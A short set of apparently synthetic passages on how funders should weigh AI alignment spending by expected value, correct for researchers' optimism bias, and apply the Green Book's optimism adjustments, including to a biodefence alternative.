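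A funder should spend the next $1 million where its expected value is highest. Suppose alignment is 70% likely to be easy. The next $1 million of easy-world work produces 2 units of value if alignment is easy, and the next $1 million of hard-world work produces 20 if it is hard. The expected values are 1.4 and 6, so the hard-world work should get the money even though the hard world is less likely. Some people suggest dividing money according to the chance of each world, which here would put 70% into easy-world work, but this treats the stakes in the two worlds as equal. A project should get credit for the huge stakes of a hard world only if it reduces the chance of a catastrophe. A tool that only stops a chatbot from inventing refund policies doesn't do that, even if it has "safety" in its name.

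Researchers who estimate the value of their own field may make all of these mistakes unintentionally. The bias can be hard to see because each number looks reasonable by itself. The clearest sign is that every doubtful number favors their field. If audit researchers overstate the amount at stake, the share removed and the chance that nobody else would do the work by 30% each, their result is too high by a factor of about 2.2 (1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3). The true value of the audits would then be about 2.2 instead of 4.8, and the alternative would be worth more.

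The Green Book requires officials to correct for optimism by raising estimated costs and lowering estimated benefits, using the average error in similar past forecasts if possible. A funder could make the same correction by comparing what past grant applicants promised with what their projects delivered. The funder also has to correct the estimate for the alternative, biodefence, because biodefence researchers want their field to look important too.
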